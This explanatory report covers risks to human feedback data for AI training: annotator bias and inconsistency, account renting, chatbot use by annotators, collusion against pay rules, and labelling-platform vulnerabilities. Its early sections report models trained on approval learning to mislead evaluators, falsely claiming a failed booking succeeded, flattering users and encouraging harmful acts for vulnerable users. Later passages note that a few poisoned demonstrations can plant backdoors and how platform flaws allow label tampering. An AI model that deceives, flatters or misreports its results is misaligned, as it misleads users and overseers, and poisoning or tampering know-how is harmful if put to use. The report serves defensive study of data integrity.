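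RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story test, and by 18.3 percentage points in the programming test. The models had learnt to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to use.

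In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's training code. The code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer correctly in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, although their paper did not mention it.

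When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, without human evaluators. The original effect also disappeared when they used the newer model with the cut stories, which suggests that it depended on more than the cuts. They accept that training on human approval can encourage deception, but dispute how much it does so in normal practice. The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore a poor estimate of the risk in a well-run project.

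The flaw is still instructive because annotators sometimes work under similar conditions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had three minutes. Someone who has to judge a legal summary without the contract, or without time to read it, can do little more than reward confident, fluent writing.

### Approval from users and the GPT-4o rollback

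Users usually rate a chatbot's answer straight away, before they know its consequences, and they often can't see what the model did to produce it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learnt to claim that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learnt to encourage drug use or theft if the user wanted approval for it.

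When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learnt to give it to those users and sensible advice to everyone else. This resembles a backdoor triggered by signs of vulnerability, although nobody planted it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase. Vulnerable users were probably easier to recognise than they would be in reality, because the researchers wrote hints of gullibility or dependence into the user descriptions.

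According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

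The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's release checks failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The update did well in standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval that had probably helped to cause it. A requester who checks biased labels against the opinions of people with the same bias will miss the bias in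 the same way. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its test and trial results are good.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

One way to separate carelessness from conviction is to ask the same person the same question again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, approximated this by comparing each annotator's ratings of similar items in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rate answers or prompts from 0 to 100. The annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

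One annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange inconsistently. They judged that 25 were non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion but had to enter a number. For example, people have little reason to prefer one polite greeting to another. In 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and emphasised different considerations each time. Four looked like misreadings of the task, and one looked like a real view that had not yet settled. The researchers classified the cases themselves and the sample was small, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

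In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Random error should not push ratings in one direction like this. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily correct. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. Inattention probably doesn't explain all the inconsistency, because they found it even among people who had passed attention checks.

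### Who the annotators are

Annotators' backgrounds and political views can influence their labels even when each person labels consistently. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call harmless African American English toxic. A model trained on their labels could learn both errors.

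Majority voting hides such differences. Suppose 30% of one group of annotators find a message toxic, and 80% of another group do. If the first group makes up 80% of all annotators, 40% overall call the message toxic and the verdict is "not toxic". If the groups were the same size, 55% would call it toxic and the verdict would be "toxic", even though opinions within each group were the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in their data. This is compatible with the toxicity findings, because a trait can affect which answer people give without affecting how consistently they give it. A requester therefore can't identify unreliable annotators from their backgrounds, but still needs to know whether one group gave most of the labels on a sensitive subject.

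These patterns suggest what a reviewer should look for:

| Cause | The same person labels the item again | Agreement with colleagues | Mistakes on factual questions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often gives a different label | Low | Scattered | More votes, more time |
| Shared bias | Gives the same label | High among those who share it | Mostly in one direction | Other annotators, source material |
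| Different readings of the rule | Usually gives the same label | Depends on how each person reads it | Depends on the rule | A clearer rule |
| Honest disagreement | Usually gives the same label | Often divides by values or background | No more than usual | Keep a record of the split |

A hostile annotator who falsifies labels on one subject would probably look like a strongly biased one, giving consistent answers with mistakes in one direction. The reviewer can set those labels aside without establishing the motive.

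### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault. If people are divided over whether a joke is offensive, a single majority label hides the division. Whether this matters depends on why the developer collected the labels, and Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

| Role | Typical question | What disagreement means | How to combine the votes |
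|---|---|---|---|
| Extension: they apply the developer's own judgement to new cases | Which answer best fits company policy? | Someone has misread the policy | Majority, checked against gold items |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this statement true? | Someone is mistaken | Majority of people qualified to judge |
| Evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | The public may be divided | Keep the percentages |
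| Authority: they decide on behalf of a wider population | Should the system be able to produce this? | The population they represent is divided | By a method the developer can defend as fair |

The developer can overrule any label it dislikes when annotators are in the extension role, but in the authority role it has agreed in advance to give their decision some weight even if it disagrees. Coyne argues that the authority role requires a random or representative group, because a single annotator doesn't have that authority. He considers kappa a suitable measure of agreement for policy and factual questions, where annotators should reach the same answer. When annotators are there to represent public opinion or act as an authority, a low kappa may only mean that the group reflects a divided population.

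The objection to averaging is convincing for questions of value, but weaker as a general rule. If 30% of annotators say that a dangerous dose is safe, recording this as a minority view would not help anyone. Keeping every dissenting vote also makes sabotage somewhat harder to detect, since a false label on a contested subject can pass for an opinion. Storing each person's vote separately helps with both problems, because the developer can still train on the majority label or the percentage who chose each label, and a reviewer can later see who dissented and on what.

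### Writing rules that annotators can follow

Telling bias, carelessness and honest disagreement apart depends largely on the question annotators are asked. Two careful annotators asked for "the better answer" may disagree because each has to decide alone whether accuracy, tone or safety matters most. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and collecting labels for each in the way that suits it.

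The requester should first decide whether a label is meant to record company policy, a fact or people's opinions, and word the question accordingly. Annotators answering factual questions need source material and enough time to read it. The requester should ask about taste or value separately, so that a pleasant tone can't make up for a false statement.

Borderline examples are the most useful, because annotators learn very little about how to label unclear cases from an obvious threat or a friendly greeting. At least some examples should pair a likeable wrong answer with a blunt correct one, because annotators are most likely to reward flattery in these cases.

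The form should also let annotators answer "cannot tell". Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the pattern of answers, which suggests that many people had been inventing an opinion. Careless annotators may use the option to save time, so a reviewer should look at the work of anyone who chooses it far more often than everyone else. If many people choose it on the same item, the problem is probably with the item or the rule.

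Here is a vague rule of a kind that invites sycophancy:

> Choose the answer that is more helpful and supportive.

Suppose a user wants to run a 2-kilowatt heater from an extension lead rated at 5 amps, on a 230-volt supply, and asks how to hide the cable under a rug. The heater would draw about 8.7 amps, so the lead could overheat. Answer A praises the idea and explains how to do it neatly. Answer B says bluntly that the lead is unsafe. Under the vague rule, a reasonable annotator could choose A. A repaired version might read:

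Annotators first use the attached safety guide to judge whether each answer avoids false or dangerous advice, marking it yes, no or cannot tell. They then judge whether each answer clearly points out any dangerous mistake the user has made, with the same options plus not applicable. If both answers pass these two checks, annotators choose the one with the better tone or mark no preference. An answer that fails either check cannot win because of its tone. In the borderline case where the user does not give the lead's rating, an answer passes the second check if it tells the user to check the rating before plugging in the heater.

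Before full production, the requester should test the labelling rule on a small group. If each person labels a few hundred items and relabels some of them, partly reworded, several days later, the results will show whether each person is consistent and whether people agree with one another. Kappa is useful for some questions, but much less so for those where tastes can legitimately differ. Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeated items would give useful information, though nobody has established how few would be enough. Repeating 5% of a 100,000-label project would add 5,000 labels.

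The figures show where annotators disagree, but usually not why. Two people can each consistently apply their own reading of "clearly point it out", and the requester will discover the difference only by talking to them. If some accept a warning in the last line of a long answer and others don't, the requester has to decide which reading it wants and add the case to the examples. The next trial needs new items, because people who have just discussed the old ones will remember the agreed answers. The requester should also record with each label the version number of the rule used, so that if the rule is later corrected or found to have been tampered with, only the affected work has to be relabelled.

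## Choosing, checking and managing annotators

A clear labelling rule only helps if the people applying it are who they claim to be and are able and willing to follow it. An operation can check this in seven steps, each of which stops only some of the actors in the threat table.

| Step | Who it stops | Who it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify identity | Applicants with false names, people the vendor has already dismissed | An account holder who passes the check and then lends out the login |
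| 2. Test skill and safety judgement | People who can't do the work or who misread the safety rules | A skilled saboteur, who can give the right answers in a test |
| 3. Start on low-risk work | Careless annotators, whose habits soon show | A patient attacker, or the buyer of an account with a good record |
| 4. Limit each person's share | A lone annotator who ranks answers | Colluders, one person with many accounts, a writer who needs only a few bad answers |
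| 5. Separate annotation from review | Annotators who would approve their own work | A dishonest reviewer, a platform administrator |
| 6. Retest | People whose work has slipped, some account renters | A saboteur who behaves well in tests |
| 7. Withdraw access at once | A dismissed annotator with a grievance, anyone still using that person's login | Nobody who has already done the damage |

None of these steps stops an intruder who has an administrator's password.

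### Identity checks and the trade in accounts

An identity check at sign-up shows who opened an account, but someone else may do the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade annotation accounts, mainly for Scale AI's platform Outlier. Outlier's pay depends on the worker's country, so a European or American account earns more for the same task.

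One reporter posed as a Spanish resident, and a man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in the reporter's name. The reporter broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo of his identity document. The man claimed to get ten working accounts a day this way. Another seller took $100 for an account, then demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. A reporter also posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. He spoke to six interested people from Kenya, one of whom said a Canadian owner let him keep half.

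The reporters never obtained a working account, and people who trade accounts have reason to exaggerate. The investigation shows that people offer and seek accounts quite openly, but not how much of Outlier's workforce is involved. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. Some of its checks seem to work, since one man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

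Account rental is a security problem even if the renters are good annotators. The vendor doesn't know who they are, can't keep them out after dismissing them, and may count one person as 40 annotators.

Repeated identity checks make renting an account less convenient. According to Scale AI's *Privacy Policy*, the company and contractors such as the verification firm Persona check identities and skills at sign-up and at regular intervals, using selfies, identity documents and video or audio recordings. A cooperative owner can still appear for a face check and then hand the account back to the renter. Checking face and skill in the same live session is harder to defeat, because the renter would fail the face check and the owner may lack the skill.

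A live session also helps guard against false credentials. A medical licence proves only that a doctor of that name exists, so the vendor should look up the licence in the official register, match it to the applicant's identity document and then ask the applicant to work through a case during the session.

### Skill, safety judgement and the first tasks

Short tests let too many weak applicants through. Suppose that the pass mark is 80%, that a good annotator answers 90% of questions correctly and that a poor one answers 60% correctly:

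| Test | Good annotator passes | Poor annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 93% | 17% |
| 20 questions | 96% | 5% |
| 20 questions, up to three attempts | Over 99% | 15% |

Each attempt therefore needs new questions, and the vendor should limit the number of attempts.

Safety judgement needs its own test, since an expert chemist may not know which chemistry questions a model should decline. OpenAI screened applicants for the InstructGPT project partly on how well they recognised harmful outputs. The most informative test questions use borderline requests, such as a nurse asking what dose of a common drug is dangerous. If applicants must also give a one-sentence reason, the vendor can tell those who understood the rule from those who guessed.

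The test should measure whether applicants can apply the requester's rule even when they disagree with it. Such a test doesn't suit projects that collect public opinion, because choosing people who agree with the company would defeat the purpose.

New annotators should then spend their first few hundred tasks on harmless subjects, with a second person labelling the same items. This exposes carelessness, but someone who wants to falsify safety labels can work honestly until the trial ends. Completing the trial also makes an account more valuable to a buyer, so a vendor should repeat the live check before it moves anyone to sensitive work.

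### Limits on one person's share

A limit works best if it applies to each sensitive subject as well as to the whole dataset. In the earlier example, five specialists labelled 1,500 items on a dangerous subject, and three of them could falsify more than half. If nobody may label more than 5% of those items, each person gets at most 75 and the work needs at least 20 people. Falsifying more than half would then require at least 11 of them to collude. Twenty specialists are harder to find than five, so a requester may have to split the subject between vendors.

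The limit has to apply to each person rather than to each account, because someone with 11 accounts could do the same damage alone. Shared payment details are one sign that several accounts belong to the same person, although relatives may also share a bank account.

Capping the percentage of a dataset that one annotator can write gives little protection against bad demonstrations. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, 50 to 90 poisoned answers were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models trained on up to 100,000 examples. At that size, a 1% cap would let one person write 1,000 answers. Written answers on sensitive subjects therefore need a second reader, however few each person contributes.

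### Separating annotation from review

No one should approve their own answers or be tested on gold items they wrote. The platform should also assign reviewers at random. Suppose an annotator submits 100 subtly wrong answers, two of the 20 reviewers are accomplices, and honest reviewers miss half of such errors. If the annotator can choose the reviewer, all 100 get through. With random assignment, about 55 do, and if two reviewers must independently approve each answer, about 30 do. Most of the answers that pass under random assignment do so because an honest reviewer missed the error, so giving reviewers more time and better reference material may help more than looking for accomplices.

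Vendor managers need similar separation. A manager whose bonus depends on delivering a batch on time should not be the one who approves its quality.

### Retests and the end of access

Retests catch people whose knowledge is out of date or whose attention has slipped. They work best at irregular intervals and after a rule change or a long absence. A retest that looks like a normal task measures everyday work better than one the annotator can prepare for, but it can't include a live identity check, so an operation needs both kinds.

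When the vendor or requester no longer trusts an annotator, it should disable the person's login, end their active sessions and remove their access to shared documents and project chat, all at once and no later than when it tells them. It should also hold back all labels the person has produced since the last good evidence of honest work until someone has checked them.

Vendors should suspend a suspected annotator quickly but can take longer to reach a final decision, because the signs that lead to a suspension are often ambiguous. An innocent annotator needs a way to appeal and should be paid for completed work. Otherwise, the suspension may create a grievance that gives them a reason to do harm.

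### Annotators who submit chatbot answers

An annotator who passes every check may still hand the work to a chatbot. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

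Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and estimated language model use at about a third. They then assigned 720 workers to different conditions. With no restrictions, estimated use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly told workers not to use a language model and showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking workers to use their own words had almost no effect.

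These restrictions have drawbacks. When researchers directly asked workers not to use a model, the workers' summaries contained fewer of the essential keywords. Disabling copy and paste also removes a useful sign of model use, because 55% of summaries from workers who had copied text looked machine-written, compared with 9% of the others.

More recent evidence suggests the problem has persisted. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. This figure counts researchers who had ever noticed it, so it can't be compared with the 2023 estimates. They also cite 2025 research by Zhang and others in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The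 true share may be higher, since only 11 of the 31 workers most clearly caught using them in the 2023 Prolific experiment admitted it.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from chatbot-assisted ones in this kind of work, partly because detectors perform much worse on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects. The 44 researchers mostly relied on noticing a machine-like style or unusually fast work, and only five used automated detectors.

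Even with a good detector, a larger share of flags are wrong when chatbot use is rarer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of chatbot answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers come from chatbots, it flags 270 of them and 35 human answers, so about one flag in nine is wrong. If only 50 come from chatbots, it flags 45 of them and about 48 human answers, so more than half the flags are wrong. A flag can justify checking the answer more closely or discussing it live with the annotator, but it doesn't justify dismissing them.

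All these studies cover text written by general crowd workers. Chatbots are less useful to expert annotators, who often write questions that current models fail, but experts could still use them for routine explanations. Chatbot use is harder to detect in ranking than in writing, because the annotator submits only a click.

Chatbot answers aren't always worse. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that looked machine-written contained 40% of the essential keywords, against 31% for the others. But they were also much more alike, so annotators who copy the same chatbot can agree on the same mistakes. Pasting a confidential prompt into an outside chatbot also discloses it to another company. The requester should therefore state for each task whether annotators may use a chatbot, and which one, and ask them to record when they do.

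### Paying for honest labels without an answer key

Gold items can reward accuracy only where someone already knows the answer. For other items, a requester could pay annotators for agreeing with one another, but when most items have the same label, this pays almost as much for no work as for honest work. Suppose 90% of items are safe and honest annotators label each item correctly 95% of the time. Two honest annotators agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. Each labels 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of items safe, so someone who always answers "safe" without reading agrees with an honest annotator 86% of the time and earns about 95% as much as one.

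Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to fix this. One version subtracts the agreement that habit alone would produce:

pay per item = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

If two honest annotators label different items, their answers match 0.86² + 0.14² = 75.9% of the time. Honest work therefore earns 0.905 − 0.759 = 0.146 per item on average. Someone who always answers "safe" matches an honest colleague 86% of the time whether or not they label the same item, so they earn 0 on average. The numerator of Cohen's kappa uses the same subtraction.

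| What the annotator does | Partner | Match on same item | Match on different items | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels honestly | Honest | 90.5% | 75.9% | 0.146 |
| Always answers "safe" | Honest | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| Reverses every honest label | Honest | 9.5% | 24.1% | −0.146 |
| Copies a chatbot that calls 90% of items safe | Copies the same chatbot | 100% | 82% | 0.18 |
| Follows a secret rule that splits the items in half | Follows the same rule | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

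Each point must pay enough to make careful labelling worthwhile. If careful labelling takes a minute per item and the annotator's time is worth $20 an hour, a full point must pay about $2.30. Luck also has a large effect on scores in small batches. After 100 items, an honest annotator's average would typically be off by about 0.05, a third of its true value, so a bonus should cover several hundred items.

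The last two rows of the table show the main weakness. Colluders who agree on a rule unrelated to safety can earn more than three times as much as honest annotators, because they match perfectly on shared items and only half the time on others. Random pairing limits this, since a colluder and an honest annotator both earn nothing when paired with each other. In a large workforce, colluders would have to make up more than about 23% of the annotators to earn more than honest annotators, but in a team of five specialists, two colluders would be enough.

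The rule also does little to deter someone who doesn't care about pay. An annotator who reverses every label on a subject that makes up 1.5% of their tasks, and labels the rest honestly, loses about 3% of the bonus if that subject has the usual mix of safe and unsafe items. Someone who wants the false labels could easily reimburse the annotator for that amount.

Peer prediction discourages lazy annotation. It suits questions with a correct answer, but on matters of taste or value it would penalise annotators who sincerely hold a minority view.

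### Privacy complaints about Outlier

Strict vetting requires a lot of information about annotators, who are often freelancers working on their own computers. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* alleges that Scale AI's Outlier platform, which has more than 900,000 freelancers, tracks them invasively and requires biometric verification to earn money. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by the next day, when *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) described them.

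*Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes complaints in which the privacy group noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements, among other things. The group also objects to repeated, unexplained demands for identity documents and face videos, and says four workers who asked for copies of their data received no answer. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* adds that some of the trackers belong to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and that Persona, an identity verification company, may collect location and credit data.

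Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and protect confidential projects. It also says it does not sell workers' personal data. Some projects record screen activity with a separate tool that workers switch on themselves. Outlier's screen-monitoring terms provide for about one screenshot a minute on those projects and warn that the screenshots may include private messages, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*.

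The tracking and the biometric checks should be dealt with separately. Trackers from advertising companies have no obvious use in catching rented accounts or false labels. If they send out the addresses of the pages a worker visits, as noyb alleges, they may also reveal details of confidential projects. A vendor can remove them from its work pages without weakening its vetting.

Face checks are a harder case because they are meant to stop fraud such as the trade in Outlier accounts, but they also create a store of faces and identity documents that someone could steal, as the Mercor breach showed. Centrum.cz reports that Outlier's privacy policy allows the company to keep identity data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service. A less intrusive system would repeat checks only for sensitive projects or specific warning signs, tell workers the reason for each check, and delete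 the video once it has recorded the result. It should also offer an alternative, such as a live call with a person, because consent means little if workers lose their income by refusing.

### Low pay, haste and secrecy

Critics of the industry argue that vendors cause much of the carelessness they then try to detect. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at the research group DiPLab, told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Over a ten-hour working day, that leaves three minutes for each task, so the bonus rewards workers for skipping the reading that the vendor's tests require.

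Low pay and job insecurity may also do damage indirectly. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites media reports that workers improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions. Annotators are well placed to notice a wrong gold item or a suspicious change to the guidelines, but they are less likely to report it if they think complaints lead to dismissal. Paying different rates in different countries also makes account renting profitable. Equal pay for the same task would remove much of that profit, but people in countries where a platform doesn't recruit would still have a reason to rent accounts.

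An article in Tech Policy Press describes Brazilians who worked in precarious conditions and without adequate training, checking political content and advertisements for Meta through the vendor Appen. Appen said it introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling.

Vendors can usually tell annotators what their labels are for without naming the customer. An annotator who knows that a medical answer will go to patients, for example, can judge it better than one who knows only a code name.

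These accounts describe working conditions and don't measure label quality, so they can't show how many errors better pay would prevent. Higher pay would do little to deter a saboteur with a political aim. A vendor could cheaply test the argument about haste by removing the speed bonus for a random half of its annotators and comparing the two groups' error rates on the same items.

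## Securing the labelling platform

The checks in the previous section control who gets a login. They don't help if a software flaw lets an ordinary user act as an administrator. Researchers have found many flaws in labelling tools, including some of this kind.

Labelling software is an unusual target because most of its users are strangers to the organisation that owns the data. A flaw that requires a login is therefore more worrying than in ordinary office software, where the people with logins are employees. A labelling platform may have hundreds of freelancers, some of whom rent out their accounts. It shows them prompts, model answers and web pages from outside, in the same browser session that carries their permissions. The platform usually holds keys to the requester's cloud storage, and it can write to the records a model will train on.

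Most of the public evidence concerns two open-source tools. Label Studio, maintained by HumanSignal, handles many types of data, including text. CVAT, the Computer Vision Annotation Tool, handles images and video and has added audio tasks. Each publicly disclosed flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high. Organisations use different versions of the scale, so their scores for the same flaw can differ.

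### Changing another organisation's labels

NVD's *CVE-2026-76073 Detail*, an August 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Label Studio. Any logged-in user can read, change or delete other organisations' annotations on the same installation, because the software doesn't check that an annotation belongs to the user's organisation. VulnCheck's *Label Studio through 1.23.0 Cross-Organization Annotation Access via Unscoped AnnotationAPI Queryset* lists all versions up to and including 1.23.0 as affected and rates the flaw's severity 8.7. Neither entry names a version that fixes it.

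The score understates the risk to a requester because VulnCheck set its rating for harm to other systems to none. A model trained on the altered labels would be one such system, and the harm to it could last much longer than the harm to the platform.

NVD's description also suggests a weakness within a single organisation. Label Studio's open-source code has separate permissions for viewing, changing and deleting annotations, but it grants all three to any logged-in user. If nothing else restricts access, an annotator has the same control over stored labels as a project manager in the same organisation.

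CraftedSignal's *IDOR Vulnerability in Label Studio Annotation API* (2026) recommends that, until a fix is available, administrators limit the installation to trusted users and search the server logs for ordinary accounts that request unusually large numbers of annotations. The logs are also worth searching after an update, because the update won't undo changes an intruder has already made.

### Taking over another user's account

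Five flaws from 2026 allow stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves code where the platform should accept only harmless text or a picture. When another user opens the page, their browser runs the code with their permissions.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22033 | Label Studio up to 1.22.0 | 1.23.0 | 8.6 | Any login |
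| CVE-2026-23516 | CVAT 2.2.0 to 2.54.0 | 2.55.0 | 8.6 | Permission to create labels, or a victim who uploads the attacker's image |
| CVE-2026-44369 | CVAT 2.5.0 to 2.63.0 | 2.64.0 | 8.5 | Permission to create or edit an annotation guide |
| CVE-2026-65986 | CVAT 2.5.0 to 2.66.0 | 2.67.0 | 8.5 | Permission to attach files to a guide |
| CVE-2026-73220 | CVAT 2.68.0 until 2.70.0 | 2.70.0 | 8.5 | Permission to write a guide for an audio task |

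In the Label Studio case, the code can obtain the victim's API token, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22033 Detail*. With the token, the attacker no longer needs the victim's browser. The CVAT label flaw gives an attacker temporary access to everything the victim can reach, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-23516*.

Annotation guides are an effective place to plant such code because every annotator on a project should read them. *CVE-2026-44369* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the first of the three guide flaws, which was in the guide's text. In OSV, an open database of software flaws, *CVE-2026-65986* (2026) covers files attached to guides, and *CVE-2026-73220* (2026) covers the guides for audio tasks. An operation that installed 2.64.0 to fix the first flaw was still exposed to the second, and one that moved from 2.67.0 to 2.68.0 became exposed to the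 third.

Published severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws to fix first, because they vary by source. For CVE-2026-22033, NVD shows 8.6, GitLab's *CVE-2026-22033* (2026) gives 8.1, and vuln.today's *Label Studio* gives 5.4 (medium). An operation with hundreds of freelance annotators should use the highest score, because the flaw requires no access beyond a login.

### Reaching internal systems and other customers' files

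A labelling platform often runs inside a company's network, where it can contact systems that outsiders can't. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the platform's server send a request to one of these systems. On a cloud server, the request may reach the internal metadata service, which can issue temporary credentials for the company's other cloud resources.

| Flaw in Label Studio | What an attacker gains | Affected versions | Severity |
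|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-72560 | Access to internal systems through the feature that imports data from a web address | Up to 1.24.0.dev0, a development version | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-85179 | Access to internal systems through webhooks, and a way to send annotation data out | Up to 1.23.0 | 8.4 |
| CVE-2026-85211 | Other customers' files in cloud storage | Up to 1.23.0 | 8.3 |

(A webhook is a message that the platform automatically sends to another program when, for example, a task is completed.) An attacker needs only a login to exploit the first two flaws. For the third, OSV's *CVE-2026-85211* (2026) describes an attacker who creates a separate organisation on the same installation and then retrieves files that belong to others.

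Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72560* (2026) attributes the import flaw to a protective setting that is off by default. Administrators can turn this setting on without waiting for an update. The advisories for the other two flaws list neither a setting like this nor a fixed version.

These three flaws mainly let an attacker read data rather than change it, so they affect labels less directly. An attacker could use credentials from the metadata service to change stored labels if those credentials allow writing to the storage, and could also find gold items or rubrics in another customer's files.

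### Excess privilege, overwritten files and code execution

The remaining flaws are all in CVAT, and all have fixes.

| Flaw | What an attacker gains | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23526 | Full administrator rights | 1.0.0 to 2.54.0 | 2.55.0 | 8.8 | Staff status |
| CVE-2025-64485 | Overwriting files on a shared drive | 2.4.0 to 2.48.1 | 2.49.0 | 5.3 or 7.1 | The ordinary User role |
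| CVE-2026-47682 | Overwriting files on the server | 1.6.0 to 2.64.0 | 2.65.0 | 7.1 | Write access to connected cloud storage, or permission to connect new storage |
| CVE-2025-23045 | Running code in an isolated part of the system | Before 2.26.0 | 2.26.0 | 8.8 | Any login, if the platform runs certain tracking functions |

Staff users in CVAT are meant to have fewer rights than full administrators, but they could grant themselves the rest. *CVE-2026-23526* (2026), from the Croatian computer emergency team CERT.hr, advises operators who can't update to review the list of staff users and remove anyone who shouldn't be a full administrator.

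An attacker could use the two overwriting flaws to falsify training data without changing a label. Replacing the image behind a correct label makes the label wrong, but the label's history shows no change. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64485* (2025) rates the shared-drive flaw as medium, while *cvat — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* scores it 7.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-47682* (2026) describes the other flaw, which could affect any file on the server.

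The code-execution flaw is in functions that track an object across video frames so that annotators don't have to mark every one. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23045* names two, TransT and SiamMask, and advises anyone who can't update to shut them down. An attacker who controlled such a function might be able to alter the positions it suggests, which hurried annotators would often accept.

### Evidence of exploitation

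No public report describes anyone using these flaws to alter a model's training labels. According to CraftedSignal, CVE-2026-76073 is not in the catalogue of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. HOL's *CVE-2026-73220* (2026) also found no sign in November 2026 that anyone had exploited the flaw in CVAT's audio guides.

*humansignal label-studio Vulnerabilities*, a page on a site that collects security records, lists 11 flaws in total for Label Studio, none of them in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The same site has two pages for CVAT, with different totals. *cvat-ai cvat Vulnerabilities* lists 16 flaws, none of them in the catalogue, while *cvat Vulnerabilities* lists 15, including one that is. Attackers may therefore have exploited one flaw in CVAT, but the conflicting counts make this doubtful.

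A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety here. Flaws are added after someone notices and reports an attack, and a few hundred altered labels are much harder to notice than a stolen database or a locked server. The attacks would not require rare skill, since the site lists public exploit code for all 11 Label Studio flaws.

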